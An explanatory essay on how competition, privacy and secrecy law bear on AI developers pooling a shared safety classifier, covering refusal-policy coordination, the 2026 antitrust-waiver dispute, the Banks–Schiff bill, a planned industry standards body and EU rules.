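The car industry shows how joint safety work can go wrong. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's largest carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share patents on the technology free of charge. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices and had coordinated when to install them. The case ended in a settlement.

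A classifier project would raise similar questions if its members agreed on more than the classifier.

| Subject | Usually easier to defend | Much riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Splitting the cost of the classifier | Agreeing on what to charge users, or on a common safety surcharge |
| Release dates | Telling the classifier's supplier when a new model needs protection | Agreeing that nobody will release a model until a certain date |
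| Refusals | Sharing definitions and scores, with each company setting its own threshold | Agreeing on which legitimate requests everyone will refuse |
| Better safeguards | Letting each member build or buy its own | Promising not to offer anything better than the shared classifier |
| Membership | Publishing fair conditions for joining | Keeping out a rival that needs the classifier to compete |

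Refusal policies are the hardest case. A court seems unlikely to object if developers agree to refuse to give instructions for building a biological weapon, because legitimate customers would lose nothing. But if they agreed to refuse most virology questions, that would affect researchers who pay for the service. Developers now differ widely in strictness, so a vaccine laboratory can choose a less restrictive one, and a common policy could take away that choice.

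A safety motive may not be a defence under competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended as necessary for public safety. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), it ruled against dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers and claimed to be protecting patients. Developers would be in a stronger position if they could show that a shared classifier improved their products or lowered their costs, because courts count those benefits in an agreement's favour.

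An independent supplier avoids many of these problems, because each developer signs a separate contract with it. But the supplier will learn confidential information about several competitors. If it told one developer when another planned to release a model, or helped developers settle on the same refusal rules, it could become the channel for an illegal agreement between them.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

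The public argument over these questions began in September 2026. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging companies to restrain development of the most advanced systems, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly embraced it. Amodei also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

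Both companies could be right, because "coordinating on safety" covers very different activities. Developers probably don't need a waiver to write a common test or pay jointly for research. They have much more reason to want one if they plan to slow development together, since that looks like an agreement to restrict output.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, since competitors are free to express the same opinion. The suit concerns a slowdown, not a shared classifier, but it could make company lawyers more cautious about any joint project. Reassurance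 from government agencies may not be enough, because private customers can sue even if the government approves.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

The main proposal in Congress comes from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to reduce certain serious AI risks without breaking antitrust law. These risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, as well as theft of models and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's release or use if they first gave the Justice Department written notice.

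A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for one of the permitted purposes. It would also need internal controls on how it used what it received. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, lists Google among the bill's supporters. Speaking about legislation in general, Lehane said that OpenAI would back bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk: "Whatever we can get through."

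The bill had not become law by early December. Its sponsors filed an earlier version as an amendment to the annual defence bill on July 13, according to the Congressional Record for that day (2026). They introduced it as a separate bill ten days later, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105*). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and it was unclear whether the final version would contain the exemption.

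### Permission to share and permission to build

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share details of cyber threats and defences, but it doesn't necessarily let them build and run a product together. Just Security notes that the Act doesn't cover the newer risks from AI. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, the protection lasts only until December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it.

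The Banks–Schiff bill would go further, because it defines "assistance" to include software, hardware, data and staff. One developer could give another its biology classifier, or lend it engineers to help fix a weakness. Two developers could probably also argue that a joint classifier is a continuing exchange of software, data and staff. But the bill mentions "agreements" only where companies delay or limit the development or use of AI. Otherwise, it protects them when they "provide or exchange information or assistance". A court would have to decide whether that wording covers a joint company with its own budget, staff and customers.

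Several other conditions would be awkward for a classifier pool:

- The exemption covers weapons but not ordinary harassment or self-harm, so a classifier for all of these might fail the requirement of a nearly exclusive purpose.
- It doesn't protect exchanges of cost information. Under the Shapley split, members need to know what each would have spent alone, so they might want an outside accountant to collect the figures.
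- It doesn't protect boycotts, so a pool that shuts out developers for not paying would need to show that its conditions were fair.
- The government could still seek to block an arrangement that breaks antitrust law if it showed that the arrangement would probably increase the overall risk. Lawyers might cite the danger of a common failure.

A pool might therefore do better to use the existing joint-research law for the classifier and the new exemption for urgent exchanges about attacks. Just Security disagrees about how useful the existing law is, but its writers are not neutral, since their organisation advised the bill's sponsors.

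### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an organisation to set safety standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. The organisation is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), and the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce its rules.

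The authority could make it easier for developers to share a classifier by giving them a common test and trusted auditors, though nothing in these reports suggests that it would build one itself. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the working group has not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, partly because CAISI already does some of this work.

The authority is modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and courts have sometimes held that this kind of supervision takes the place of antitrust law. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but they went ahead without it after a draft White House order stalled, so their authority would probably have much less legal protection.

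Membership could also be a problem. 李 reports that the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many open-model developers, although the standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become a barrier to new competitors. Open membership and published technical reasons for each standard would help address both the commercial concern and the legal one.

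### European rules

EU law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring progress and share the benefits with consumers, provided the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains.

An EU regulation automatically exempts some joint research, generally if competitors together hold no more than 25% of the relevant market and they all have access to the results. A pool of small developers might qualify. A pool that included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably exceed the limit, depending on how officials defined the market. It could still be legal, but its members would have to assess that for themselves.

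According to the regulation, which Felstead quotes, joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners have "complementary skills, assets or activities". A group that combines a developer's engineers with a biosecurity organisation's experts fits that description well. Three developers with similar teams may have to rely more on the money they save by not repeating each other's work.

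In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other cooperation, including jointly developing software for the exhaust-cleaning system. AI developers could apply the same distinction by building a classifier together while leaving every member free to offer stronger protection.

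### User data and dangerous information

Besides competition law, privacy is an obstacle to pooling, because users may not have agreed to let one AI company send their conversations to another. The EU's data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and limits its use for new purposes. Removing names may not make a conversation anonymous, because a long one about unpublished research could still identify the scientist who wrote it.

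The Banks–Schiff bill would not solve this problem, because its exemption covers only antitrust law. By contrast, the 2015 cybersecurity law permits sharing despite other laws, but companies must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

Just Security mentions some less sensitive signals that developers could exchange, such as account details, behaviour patterns and "hashed" prompts. A hash turns a prompt into a short code, so two companies can tell whether they received the same text without showing it to each other. This helps catch someone who reuses a jailbreak word for word. But changing one word produces a different code, and developers can't use the codes to train a classifier to recognise a new attack. For training, they would do better to share synthetic conversations based on the attacks they have seen.

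Dangerous information needs different protection. Secrecy laws restrict what the government can tell a company about nuclear weapons, and export controls can limit what technical information a company shares with foreign staff or partners. Much dangerous biological knowledge isn't secret, but a well-organised collection of it could still help an attacker.

A pool can reduce this risk by limiting what each member receives. The NNSA gave Anthropic indicators to look for, which is safer than giving it weapons designs. Wittmann and colleagues arranged for IBBIS to check researchers before they receive the most sensitive data from the protein study. A classifier pool could use a similar gatekeeper to hold the hazardous examples, test each member's classifier on them and return only the scores and a description of the weaknesses.
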